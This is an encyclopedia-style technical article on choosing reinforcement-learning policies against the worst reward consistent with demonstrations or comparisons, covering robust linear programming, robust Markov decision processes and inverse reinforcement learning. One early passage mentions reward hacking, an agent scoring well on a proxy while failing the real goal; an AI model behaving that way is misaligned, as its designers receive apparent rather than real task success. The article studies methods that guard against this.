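# Robust optimization over uncertain rewards: choosing a policy against the worst reward consistent with the data

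## What is being chosen, and why the reward is uncertain

Robust optimization over uncertain rewards is a method for choosing how an agent should act when nobody knows exactly what its goal should be. In the standard theory of sequential decisions, a reward function defines the goal by assigning a number to each action in each situation, and better behaviour has a higher total. Designers often have only indirect evidence about the reward function, such as recordings of a skilled person doing the task or judgements that one outcome is better than another, and many reward functions usually fit the same evidence. The robust method considers all of them, judges each possible behaviour by the reward function under which it does worst, and picks the behaviour with the best worst case.

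The idea is currently used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to act from rewards. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as a standard problem called reward-robust reinforcement learning. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies it where designers have written a rough substitute for the real goal and worry that the agent will score well on the substitute but fail at the goal. In this method, the agent trains against every reward function with a given correlation to the substitute.

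In this problem, the agent knows how the world responds to its actions and is uncertain only about the reward. A larger literature on robust decisions covers uncertainty about those responses.

### The decision problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. It also has a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

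The thing to choose is a policy, written π: a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

J(π, r) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Ordinary planning takes r as known and looks for the policy with the largest J. Once r is in doubt, it helps to separate what the policy does from what the reward pays for it. Define the occupancy frequency d_π(s, a) as the expected number of times that π takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting γ^t. The frequencies add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. (Some authors, among them Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, multiply by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1. Nothing below depends on it.) Regrouping the sum by state and action gives

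J(π, r) = Σ_t γ^t Σ_{s,a} Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) r(s, a) = Σ_{s,a} d_π(s, a) r(s, a) = d_π·r

The return is linear in the reward. For example, if one reward function is the average of two others, then every policy's return under it is the average of its returns under those two. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) bases its whole treatment of uncertain rewards on this property. The return is generally not linear in the transition probabilities, because it depends on products of the probabilities at successive steps, so uncertainty about them is much harder to handle.

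Most problems don't need a separate reward for every state and action. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered tasks like driving, where a person can list what matters, such as speed and distance from other cars, but struggles to specify the trade-offs between them. They modelled the reward as a weighted sum of known features, r(s, a) = w·φ(s, a), with unknown weights w. A policy's return is then w·μ_π, where the feature expectations μ_π are the expected discounted totals of the features under that policy, and the uncertainty is about one weight per feature. In principle this form loses no generality, because giving each state-action pair its own feature recovers the full table, as Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) observe in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. The weights also let Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in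 *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, apply what they learn from a demonstrator in one environment to another with the same features.

### Why demonstrations do not settle the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) seeks the reward function that observed behaviour serves. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified the central difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that the reward stays unidentified even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so better recordings alone would not resolve the problem. They trace this observation to Stuart Russell in 1998.

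The simplest example is the reward function that is zero everywhere. Every policy has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that no number of further observations can rule out this reward, even observations of the same agent in new environments. Adding more demonstrators doesn't rule it out either. Kim and colleagues combine the constraints from several imperfect demonstrators and find that a constant reward still satisfies them.

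Units cause a similar problem. Multiplying r by a positive number α and adding a constant c to every entry changes each policy's return from d_π·r to α d_π·r + c/(1 − γ), which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Amin and Singh regard this ambiguity as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents, and they are right if the goal is to pick one reward and plan with it. But it matters for worst-case planning, because an adversary free to subtract any constant could make every policy's return arbitrarily low, and worst-case returns could then not rank the policies. The set of candidate rewards therefore needs a bound or a fixed scale. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, warn that it is unclear what bias a particular bound introduces.

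The data also leave the reward uncertain where the demonstrator never goes. If a reward function fits, it still fits after the reward of an action that the demonstrator never takes is lowered by any amount. The demonstrator's return stays the same, because d_π is zero there, and no other policy's return can rise. Raising that reward far enough, however, could make a detour worthwhile, and the demonstrator would no longer be optimal. The reward can change freely in both directions only where no policy can reach. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) show in *Offline Inverse RL* that, for a reward to fit, the demonstrator's actions need to be optimal only in the states that the demonstrator reaches. They also give a reward that always fits, which is 0 for doing what the demonstrator does and −1 for anything else.

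This asymmetry explains much of the caution in worst-case policies. Demonstrations limit how high the reward of reachable but unvisited places can be, but not how low, so the worst candidate reward function can make those places as bad as the reward bounds permit. Brown and colleagues mention a robot that refuses to cross an unfamiliar patch of red flooring because it might be lava.

Uncertainty about the reward would matter little if all the rewards that fit the data recommended the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a learner who wants an optimal policy needs only a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. But candidates that agree in the demonstrator's environment may disagree in another. Amin and Singh give the example of a small maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square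 x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is also rewarding, though less than x, and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path allows. Both explanations predict the same moves in this maze. If the walls were moved so that x was eleven steps away and y only four, an agent of the second kind might well head for y, while an agent of the first kind would have no reason to.

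A reward inferred from behavior can be far from the true one. Amin and Singh ran simulations on 10 × 10 grids with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. They gave a standard IRL heuristic the agent's complete policy in a single maze, and tried 100 random mazes with ten settings of the heuristic's tuning parameter. Even for the best combination, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5, over half the highest reward. Grid worlds are simple, but the learner there had better information than real demonstrations provide.

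A comparison such as "this path is at least as good as that one" rules out some reward functions but leaves a great many possible. Yet most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the data and plan as if it were the true one, according to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025). Another common response is to add assumptions until only one candidate remains. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) instead describes the ambiguity that remains under given data and assumptions. Robust optimization starts from such a description, the consistent set R, which contains every reward function that the data and the stated assumptions leave possible.

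### Choosing against the worst reward

The robust problem is then

max over π of min over r in R of J(π, r)

For a fixed policy, the inner minimum finds the reward in R under which that policy earns least. The outer maximum picks the policy for which this lowest figure is highest. Huang and colleagues describe the problem as a zero-sum game in which the agent first commits to a policy, and an adversary who sees it then picks the consistent reward that gives that policy the lowest return. The adversary is just a way of picturing the inner minimum. The policy's true return is guaranteed to be at least the worst-case figure if the true reward lies anywhere in R, but there is no such guarantee if it lies outside R.

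The adversary picks one reward function for the whole run, knowing the policy's action probabilities but not which actions will be sampled. The agent does not observe its rewards as it acts. Both rules matter in a minimal example from Grand-Clément, which has one state, two actions (left and right), and two reward functions in R. One gives 1 for left and 0 for right, and the other gives the reverse. An agent that goes left with probability x has a worst-case expected return of min(x, 1 − x)/(1 − γ), so the best policy chooses each action with probability 1/2 at every step. With γ = 0.9, this guarantees an expected return of 5, whereas always choosing the same action guarantees 0.

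An agent that could observe its rewards would do better. It would toss the coin once, see whether it got paid, and know which action to take from then on, for an expected return of 9.5. It has this advantage because R contains only the two extremes. Grand-Clément proves that the advantage disappears when R is closed, bounded and convex, where convex means that R also contains every mixture of its members. In the example, the adversary can then choose the reward that pays ½ for either action, so the agent learns nothing from observing its rewards and its expected return is 5 again.

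Planning on one inferred reward does best when the inference is right but guarantees nothing when it is wrong. Planning on the average of the candidate rewards in R is the same as maximizing the average return over them, because return is linear in the reward. The resulting policy does well on average, but it can do terribly under a few candidates if high returns under the others compensate.

### Two routes

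A small example from Huang and colleagues shows how several ways of being cautious differ. An agent in a grid world can take one of two routes, top or bottom. The reward has two basic candidates, w1 and w2, and the agent has watched a demonstrator take the top route.

| Route | Return under w1 | Return under w2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top (the demonstrator's) | 100 | 70 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 |

If the demonstrator were flawless, choosing the top route would rule out w2, under which the bottom route is better by 20. Huang and colleagues assume only that the demonstrator's return is within ε of the best possible, with ε = 25. A shortfall of 20 is within that limit, so w2 stays in the consistent set, along with w1 and every mixture of the two.

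The agent must choose a route. It knows all the numbers in the table but can't tell which column applies. Copying the demonstrator is better under w1 and worse under w2.

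## Where robust optimization came from and how it reached sequential decisions

For choices of this kind, where nobody can say how probable each possibility is, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s to take the option whose worst result is best. An agent following this maximin rule takes the bottom route, which never returns less than 90. Wald had statisticians in mind, who must settle on a procedure without knowing the true state of the world, and described their position as a zero-sum game against nature. (Leonard Savage soon argued for minimizing regret instead.)

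Wald's rule doesn't specify which possibilities to consider, or how to find the best option when there are infinitely many options and possibilities. Robust optimization is largely the study of these two problems.

### Soyster's inexact linear programs

An early attempt came from linear programming, a standard method for planning production and transport. A linear program maximizes one weighted sum, such as the profit from a mix of products, while keeping other weighted sums, such as the machine time they take, within limits. The weights are data, and usually someone has measured or guessed them. Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, gave each activity a whole set of possible resource needs instead of a single estimate. Write K_j for the convex set belonging to activity j, x_j ≥ 0 for the level at which the planner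 runs it, and K for the set of resource totals that the planner can supply. A plan is acceptable if

x₁K₁ + x₂K₂ + … + xₙKₙ ⊆ K

which means that the resources suffice whichever members of the sets turn out to be the true ones.

Later accounts differ about the shape of these sets. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2007), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, call them ellipsoids, while Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, say Soyster used intervals. In the abstract of his note, Soyster requires only that the sets be convex, which allows either shape.

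The shape of the uncertainty set matters little when each resource has an upper limit. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski explain in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* that each activity then contributes one coefficient to each limit, and the sets for different activities are independent, so all the coefficients in a limit can take their largest values at once. An ellipsoid therefore has the same effect as the smallest box around it. They call this kind of uncertainty "extremely conservative" because real errors seldom all go the wrong way together.

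Falk (1976) and Singh (1982) followed up on Soyster's work, but the idea attracted little other attention until the late 1990s. Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski came to it from engineering. *Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1998) opens with the example of a cantilever arm made of thin bars, designed to be as stiff as possible under one intended load. A stray force a tenth as large could make its compliance, a measure of how much it gives, more than 3,000 times higher than under the intended load. A design that allowed for stray forces removed the problem, and its compliance under the intended load was only 0.24% higher. Laurent El Ghaoui, with Hervé Lebret and François Oustry, developed much the same approach at about the same time, mainly for semidefinite programs, whose constraints involve matrices.

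### What protection costs in one constraint

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski gave the method its central construction, the robust counterpart, which requires each uncertain constraint to hold for every value of the data in a chosen uncertainty set. This usually produces infinitely many constraints, so the main task is to find a short equivalent list.

Suppose a workshop has 840 minutes of machine time. One product takes about 15 minutes per unit and another about 20, and each estimate could be wrong by up to a fifth, which is 3 minutes for the first and 4 for the second. If the workshop makes x₁ and x₂ units, the robust counterpart requires

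a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ ≤ 840 for every (a₁, a₂) in the uncertainty set U

A plan passes if it passes for the largest value that the left side can take, so a single maximum can replace the whole list. If U is a box, in which the two times vary independently, both take their highest values:

(15 + 3)x₁ + (20 + 4)x₂ ≤ 840

For an ellipsoid, write a₁ = 15 + 3u₁ and a₂ = 20 + 4u₂, with u₁² + u₂² ≤ 1. Either time can still reach its upper limit, but not while the other is above its estimate. The errors add 3x₁u₁ + 4x₂u₂ minutes, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the most this can be is the length of the vector (3x₁, 4x₂). The constraint becomes

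15x₁ + 20x₂ + √((3x₁)² + (4x₂)²) ≤ 840

If the workshop makes the products in pairs, one of each, the numbers are easy to compare.

| Uncertainty set | Worst-case minutes per pair | Pairs in 840 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None (trust the estimates) | 35 | 24 |
| At most one time is wrong | 39 | 21.5 |
| Ellipsoid | 40 | 21 |
| Box | 42 | 20 |

The box reduces output by a sixth and the ellipsoid by an eighth. The ellipsoid reduces it less because it excludes the corner of the box where both times are highest. If both times were that high, 21 pairs would take 882 minutes and the plan would fail.

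The gap widens with more coefficients. If n errors all matter equally, the box's margin is proportional to n and this ellipsoid's to √n, so with 100 coefficients the box's margin is ten times as large. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski use probability to justify the smaller margin. If the errors are normally distributed and the ellipsoid extends Ω standard deviations from the estimates, the chance of breaking the constraint is at most exp(−Ω²/2), or about one in a million for Ω = 5.24. They add that this reasoning requires strong grounds to believe that the errors are random and that extreme ones are rare. We often have no such grounds when the uncertainty is about a reward function. The true reward is one fixed function that nobody has written down, and there may be no reason to think that the errors in its entries are independent.

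The second row of the table is an example of the budget of uncertainty that Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim introduced in 2004. The planner picks a number Γ and guards against any Γ of the coefficients going to their limits while the rest stay at their estimates. Setting Γ = 0 means using the estimates as they are, and with two coefficients, Γ = 2 gives the box. Bertsimas and colleagues show that the counterpart can still be written as a linear program, whereas an ellipsoid leads to a conic quadratic program, which needs more elaborate solvers.

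Ben-Tal and Nemirovski compare the box and the ellipsoid on a more realistic problem, an antenna made of 40 rings whose settings should keep stray radiation low. With exact settings, the ordinary optimum had a stray level of 0.018. With random errors of 0.1% in the settings, its level ranged from 97 to 536 over a hundred trials. The ellipsoidal design kept the level at about 0.065 and the box design at about 0.110. When the errors grew to 2%, twenty times what either design allowed for, the ellipsoidal design violated a constraint by up to 0.009, while the box design violated none.

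### The NETLIB test

To see how common this problem was beyond the antenna example, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, tested 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection, mostly from real applications, that developers use to test solvers. They treated simple numbers and all coefficients in equality constraints as exact, and the remaining coefficients, such as −8.598819, as measurements with some error. Then they solved each program in the usual way, changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01%, and checked whether the solution still satisfied the constraints.

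In 13 of the 90 programs, the solution now violated some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* (Nemirovski, 2012) adds that the violation exceeded 100% in six of the 13 and reached 210,000% in the worst, a program named PILOT4.

One constraint of PILOT4 shows how tiny errors do this. At the computed optimum, the left side subtracts terms totalling about 104,935 from a term of about 104,958. The difference must be at least 23.4, and the solver made it exactly 23.4. An error of 0.1% in the subtracted terms comes to about 105, four and a half times the required difference. Optimization tends to produce such solutions because it pushes to the limits that the data appear to allow.

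When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski solved robust counterparts of the vulnerable programs, allowing for errors of 0.1%, the objective never got worse by more than 1%. Box and ellipsoidal uncertainty sets gave similar results. Their 1998 paper suggests this is because practical problems often have a large region of nearly optimal solutions, and an ordinary solver returns a point on the edge of that region while the robust method looks for one further inside.

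The study is a strong reason to check how sensitive a solution is, since nothing about the 13 programs revealed the problem beforehand. It is weaker evidence that robust solutions sacrifice little performance in general, because the errors were only a fraction of a percent, while rewards that fit the same demonstrations can differ enormously. In the two-route example, no route is nearly optimal under both candidate rewards.

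The reward problem does have the same mathematical form. An uncertain objective can always become an uncertain constraint with the help of one extra variable t. Choosing a policy against the worst reward in R then means choosing occupancy frequencies d to

maximize t subject to d·r ≥ t for every r in R

where d must be the frequencies of some policy. This is the robust counterpart of an ordinary planning problem, with the reward in the place of the machine times. Uncertain transition probabilities do not fit the pattern so neatly.

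### Robust Markov decision processes

The workshop fixes its whole plan before anyone learns the true times. In *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call such decisions "here and now" and contrast them with "wait and see" decisions, such as a shop's later orders, which can depend on the demand so far. A plan for "wait and see" decisions consists of rules instead of numbers, and finding the best rules is usually intractable. Dynamic programming seemed to them the only technique that could find them, given suitable structure.

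A Markov decision process supplies that structure when its data are certain. Let V(s) be the best return available from state s onwards. Then

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′. This is the Bellman equation. A planner can start from any guess at V and apply the right side to every state again and again. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 about 22 sweeps cut it tenfold.

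Satia and Lave brought the worst case into this equation in 1973, the year of Soyster's note. They gave each state and action its own set U(s, a) of possible next-state distributions:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} p(s′) V(s′) ]

The adversary makes a small choice within each step, and repeated sweeps still converge. In 2005 Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and El Ghaoui gave the model its modern form. They showed how to compute the inner minimum quickly for several natural kinds of set, such as all distributions within a given distance of an estimate.

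The equation lets the adversary find the worst distribution for each state and action separately, so its answer is right only if all those choices can be true together. A set that allows every combination of choices is called rectangular, like a rectangle in the plane, where any permitted x can go with any permitted y.

Grand-Clément gives an example in which the assumption fails, and it is easiest to follow as a story about weather. A trader will go to pitch A or pitch B on the toss of a coin. At A the trader sells ice cream, earning 1 on a dry day and nothing on a wet one. At B the trader can stay idle for 0, or sell umbrellas and earn 1 if it rains and lose 1 if it doesn't. The chance of rain p is the same at both pitches and could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the trader decides to sell umbrellas half the time on reaching B. The expected return is

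½(1 − p) + ½ · ½(2p − 1) = ¼

whatever p is, because the umbrellas insure the ice cream.

Dynamic programming does not account for this. At A it takes the worst chance of rain to be 1, which makes the pitch worth 0. At B it takes the worst chance to be 0, so the trader stays idle and the pitch is also worth 0. The total is 0, which would be correct if the weather at the two pitches could differ. An analyst who adopts rectangularity to make the calculation work is planning against an adversary who can send rain to one pitch and sunshine to the other. In this example the extra caution removes the whole guarantee. In a real problem the loss depends on how strongly the uncertain quantities are linked, and it could be large if the same faulty sensor or the same weather affects many states.

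Ben-Tal and Nemirovski showed that treating the uncertainty in each constraint of a linear program separately does not change the robust counterpart, because each constraint must hold for its own worst-case data anyway. However, treating the uncertainty in each state's reward separately can lower a policy's worst-case return. The return adds up rewards from many states, and separating them ignores links that could let a gain in one state offset a loss in another.

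In 2013, Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem proposed a milder form of the assumption, called s-rectangularity, in which the adversary still chooses independently in each state but may link its choices for different actions in the same state. The older model, in which every state-action pair is independent, is now known as sa-rectangular. The milder assumption makes each step harder to compute. In an sa-rectangular problem, the planner compares the actions' worst cases and takes the best, so a policy without randomization is enough. In an s-rectangular problem, the planner solves a small game in every state, and the best policy may have to randomize. Grand-Clément gives a two-state example with whole-number rewards where the best probability for one action is √3 − 1, about 0.73, whereas a linear program with rational data never forces an irrational answer.

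Without either assumption, even checking a single fixed policy can be intractable. One proof uses a network of states in which only the agent's starting state has a reward. The adversary picks the transitions to delay the agent's return, but the probabilities of entering each state must add up to one, which links the states. The longest possible delay is a tour that visits every state once before returning, so finding the worst case would settle whether the network has such a tour, a classic NP-hard problem. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem also proved that the best policy for a non-rectangular set may need to depend on the past, since earlier transitions can reveal the true probabilities.

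### Uncertain rewards and the theory in 2026

Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum studied an early version of the problem with uncertain rewards in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003). A robot had to cross an area where an opponent placed sensors, and it was penalized for being seen. The robot knew how its own movements worked but not where the sensors were, so it faced a known set of possible cost functions, which are rewards with the sign reversed. The opponent chose one after the robot had committed to a policy. The best policy usually randomized between paths, because an opponent who could predict the path would watch it. They solved this game with their double-oracle algorithm. The same mathematics applies when the reward is simply unknown, with the set of rewards consistent with the data replacing the possible sensor positions.

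An sa-rectangular reward set lets the reward for each state-action pair vary independently within its own range. The worst reward function then sets every entry to its lowest value, whatever the policy, because occupancy frequencies are never negative. The robust problem reduces to ordinary planning with the lowest rewards, and the agent has no reason to hedge. In the earlier left-or-right example, randomizing evenly guaranteed a return of 5. The smallest sa-rectangular set containing both candidate reward functions also contains one that gives 0 for both actions, so the guarantee drops to 0 for every policy.

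Reward sets that come from demonstrations are rarely rectangular. The constraint that the demonstrator's return was within ε of the best possible applies to rewards along whole paths, so it links the rewards of many different states. The planner can keep those links, since the return is linear in the reward and the inner minimum does not have to be taken state by state.

By late 2026 the theory of rectangular problems is well developed. Grand-Clément's notes collect results from several papers and show that for closed, bounded, convex s-rectangular sets, there is always a policy that does not depend on the past and is optimal from every starting state. The notes also prove that rectangularity is, in a precise sense, the weakest assumption under which dynamic programming gives the right answer for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors. This rules out a general dynamic programming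 method for linked transitions, although one may still exist for special cases.

Efficient computation is less settled. One exact linear program for sa-rectangular problems needs a separate set of variables for every deterministic policy, and a problem with 20 states and three actions has about 3.5 billion such policies. Grand-Clément also describes three families of non-rectangular sets that remain tractable under further assumptions. One of them, called "lightning does not strike twice", limits how many states may depart from their estimated transitions, much as Bertsimas and Sim's budget limits how many coefficients may be wrong.

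## Turning data into a set of consistent rewards

To apply these methods to rewards, a planner first has to build the set R of rewards consistent with the data. The planner's assumption about how the data was produced can matter as much as the data. For example, a recording of a driver leaves one set of rewards if the planner assumes the driver is flawless, a larger set if the driver is assumed to be good but not perfect, and a much smaller set if the driver is assumed to make random mistakes of a known kind.

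### What a demonstration rules out

Suppose the demonstrator is optimal, and let V_E(s) be the return that π_E collects from state s onwards. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell began with rewards that depend only on the state. The immediate reward is then the same whatever the agent does, so an action can only be better or worse because of where it leads. The demonstrator is optimal from every state exactly when

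Σ_{s′} [P(s′ | s, a_E) − P(s′ | s, a)] V_E(s′) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a

where a_E is the action that the demonstrator takes in s. In words, switching once to another action and then going back to the demonstrator's policy never helps.

V_E also depends on the reward, but only linearly, since V_E = (I − γP_E)⁻¹ r, where P_E is the matrix of transition probabilities under π_E. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, substitute this to get linear inequalities in r alone, one for each state and each action the demonstrator does not take in that state. A grid of 100 squares with five actions gives 400 inequalities. Each one keeps only the rewards on one side of a plane through the origin, so the rewards that satisfy all of them form a cone.

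There is also a recipe for producing every member of the set, and it works for rewards that depend on actions as well. Pick any number V(s) for each state and any penalty A(s, a) ≥ 0 for each action that the demonstrator doesn't take, with A(s, a) = 0 for the actions it does take. Then set

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − A(s, a)

V(s) is then the best return available from s, and A(s, a) is the loss from taking a there. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of both descriptions for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Even a flawless demonstration leaves the reward largely undetermined. With S states and A actions, a deterministic demonstrator leaves S values and S(A − 1) penalties to choose, which is as many free numbers as the reward table has entries, and constrains only the signs of the penalties.

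These descriptions require knowing what the demonstrator would do in every state. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) points out that earlier definitions of the set also required this, although recordings cover only the states the demonstrator visits. Lazzati and colleagues show that if a reward has to fit every action the demonstrator might have taken in an unseen state, it must make all actions there equally good. A worst-case planner should instead keep every reward that fits at least one way the demonstrator might have behaved.

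### Demonstrators who make mistakes

For a demonstrator within ε of optimal, the condition is

J(π_E, r) ≥ J(π, r) − ε for every policy π

There is one inequality per policy, far too many to list. However, it is easy to test a single reward: find the best policy under it and see whether the demonstrator falls short by more than ε. Kim and colleagues also give a short equivalent list. Let ρ(s) be the probability of starting in s. A reward r fits if there are numbers v(s) such that

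v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every s and a

Σ_s ρ(s) v(s) − d_E·r ≤ ε

where d_E stands for the demonstrator's occupancy frequencies. Numbers that satisfy the first line are at least as high as the best return from each state, so their average over starting states is an upper limit on what any policy can earn. The second line puts the demonstrator within ε of that limit. Both lines are linear in r and v together, so the consistent set is convex and a linear program can search it. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) defines a similar loosened set for continuous states and actions, restricted to cost functions that change at a limited rate.

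A different assumption is that the demonstrator errs at random, and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. One common model has the demonstrator maximize the return plus λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how random they are. The fitting rewards are then

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + λ log π_E(a | s)

as Cao and colleagues proved. The penalty for an action was free before, and now the frequency of the action determines it. Only one number per state is left to choose. (A close variant of this model, with a slightly different last term, is the usual starting point for Bayesian IRL.)

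A single state with two actions illustrates how much stronger this is. If a flawless demonstrator always picks the second action, we can infer only that its reward is at least as high as the first's. If a randomly erring demonstrator picks the second action two thirds of the time, we can infer that its reward is higher by exactly λ log 2, or about 0.69λ. Cao and colleagues also show that if the same demonstrator acts in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, the data determine the reward up to a constant. A worst-case planner would then have almost no uncertainty about the reward to guard against. But this precision depends entirely on the model of the errors, including the value of λ, and if people err in some other way, the true reward can easily lie outside the set.

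### Comparisons and direct statements

Let G(ω, r) be the discounted sum of rewards r along a trajectory ω, a recorded sequence of states and actions. If someone judges ω₂ to be at least as good as ω₁, then G(ω₁, r) ≤ G(ω₂, r). We can check this single linear inequality in r without knowing the transition probabilities, because the trajectories already record what happened. A demonstration gives more information, since it compares the demonstrator's policy with every other policy at once, but using it requires knowing what the other policies would have led to.

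A planner may also know something about the reward directly. Huang and colleagues allow any linear inequality on the feature weights, for example because a particular policy is known to earn more than some threshold. Lazzati and Metelli, in their paper on robustness, accept almost any statement that restricts the reward, such as that one action is worth 80% of a whole trajectory. They collect the common kinds of feedback in a table, which looks like this in the present notation:

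| Evidence | Rewards that fit |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | J(π_E, r) = max over π of J(π, r) |
| The demonstrator is within ε of optimal | J(π_E, r) ≥ max over π of J(π, r) − ε |
| The demonstrator errs at random | π_E maximizes return plus λ × entropy |
| Trajectory ω₂ is at least as good as ω₁ | G(ω₁, r) ≤ G(ω₂, r) |
| A share q of judgements favours ω₁ over ω₂ | G(ω₁, r) − G(ω₂, r) = log(q / (1 − q)) |
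| Policy π₂ is at least as good as π₁ | J(π₁, r) ≤ J(π₂, r) |
| A share q of judgements favours π₁ over π₂ | J(π₁, r) − J(π₂, r) = log(q / (1 − q)) |

The rows with shares use the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which people disagree more often about options of similar value. If 75% of judgements favour ω₁, its return must be higher by log 3, about 1.1. Lazzati and Metelli introduced the types of feedback in the last two rows. In their example, someone watches two drivers and says which is better, and the aim is to learn the goals of the person judging rather than those of either driver.

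### Combining the constraints

Each piece of evidence constrains the reward to a set. The planner keeps the rewards that lie in all of these sets, so R is their intersection. If the constraints are all true, R contains the true reward. New evidence can shrink R but never enlarge it, and R is convex if each of the sets is convex.

Intersecting sets is also a simple way to learn from demonstrators in different environments. Huang and colleagues give each demonstrator a separate environment and a separate allowed shortfall ε_i, and assume only that the same feature weights apply throughout. They tested this on cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright. They put a blue block to the left of the centre and a yellow block to the right, and did not give the agent the reward for passing either. One expert demonstrated with only the blue block present and kept to the right.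 An agent that learned from this expert alone stayed in a narrow range near the centre and avoided both blocks. A second expert demonstrated with only the yellow block present and also went right. With both experts' data, the agent ranged further to the right, because the second expert's data ruled out the rewards that made the yellow block harmful.

Kim and colleagues give a short proof of a sufficient condition for a new demonstrator to shrink the set of consistent rewards. They scale occupancy frequencies to add up to 1 and consider only non-negative rewards that also add up to 1. Suppose that earlier demonstrators have together visited N different state-action pairs. The reward that assigns 1/N to each of those pairs and zero to all others is consistent with every earlier demonstrator, because each earns 1/N, the maximum possible. If a new demonstrator spends a fraction α of the time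 on other pairs, they fall short of that maximum by α/N. When the allowed shortfall is smaller than α/N, this reward is ruled out and the set shrinks. With N = 50 and α = 0.2, the allowed shortfall must be below 0.004, which is small in absolute terms but is a fifth of the maximum under this reward.

So demonstrators can be useful even if none is good, provided they are good at different things. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. They picked one reward from the consistent set and measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible under that reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward to the pooled data using a model of random errors, it barely dropped, from 0.564 to 0.550. In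 a second test, five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned to score answers. It scored the right answer higher than a nearly right one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five, while the maximum-entropy method averaged 32%. These results suggest that the intersection retains information that pooling loses, but they don't test worst-case planning, because the method picks the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy.

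The set can still be wide after several pieces of evidence, even when the reward has only three unknown numbers. Lazzati and Metelli simulated a person, Alice, who values three kinds of object on a road. They generated one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons, and asked how much better one policy was than another under her reward. The true difference was 0.39. The rewards consistent with all six pieces of feedback allowed any difference from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback didn't determine which policy was better.

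### What finite samples do to the constraints

So far the demonstrator's policy has been known exactly, but in practice the planner estimates d_E by counting visits in a finite number of recordings. If the absolute errors in the estimated frequencies add up to at most η and all rewards lie in [−1, 1], the estimated return d_E·r is wrong by at most η under every candidate reward. Replacing ε by ε + η therefore keeps every reward that would have been kept with exact data. With γ = 0.9 the frequencies add up to 10, so a total error of 2% means loosening the constraint by 0.2. Errors in the transition probabilities require loosening it further, because they affect the estimate of the best policy's return.

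No finite sample gives certainty about η. Huang and colleagues note that, by standard probability bounds, such inequalities hold with high probability given a reasonable number of trajectories, often high enough for a planner to treat them as certain.

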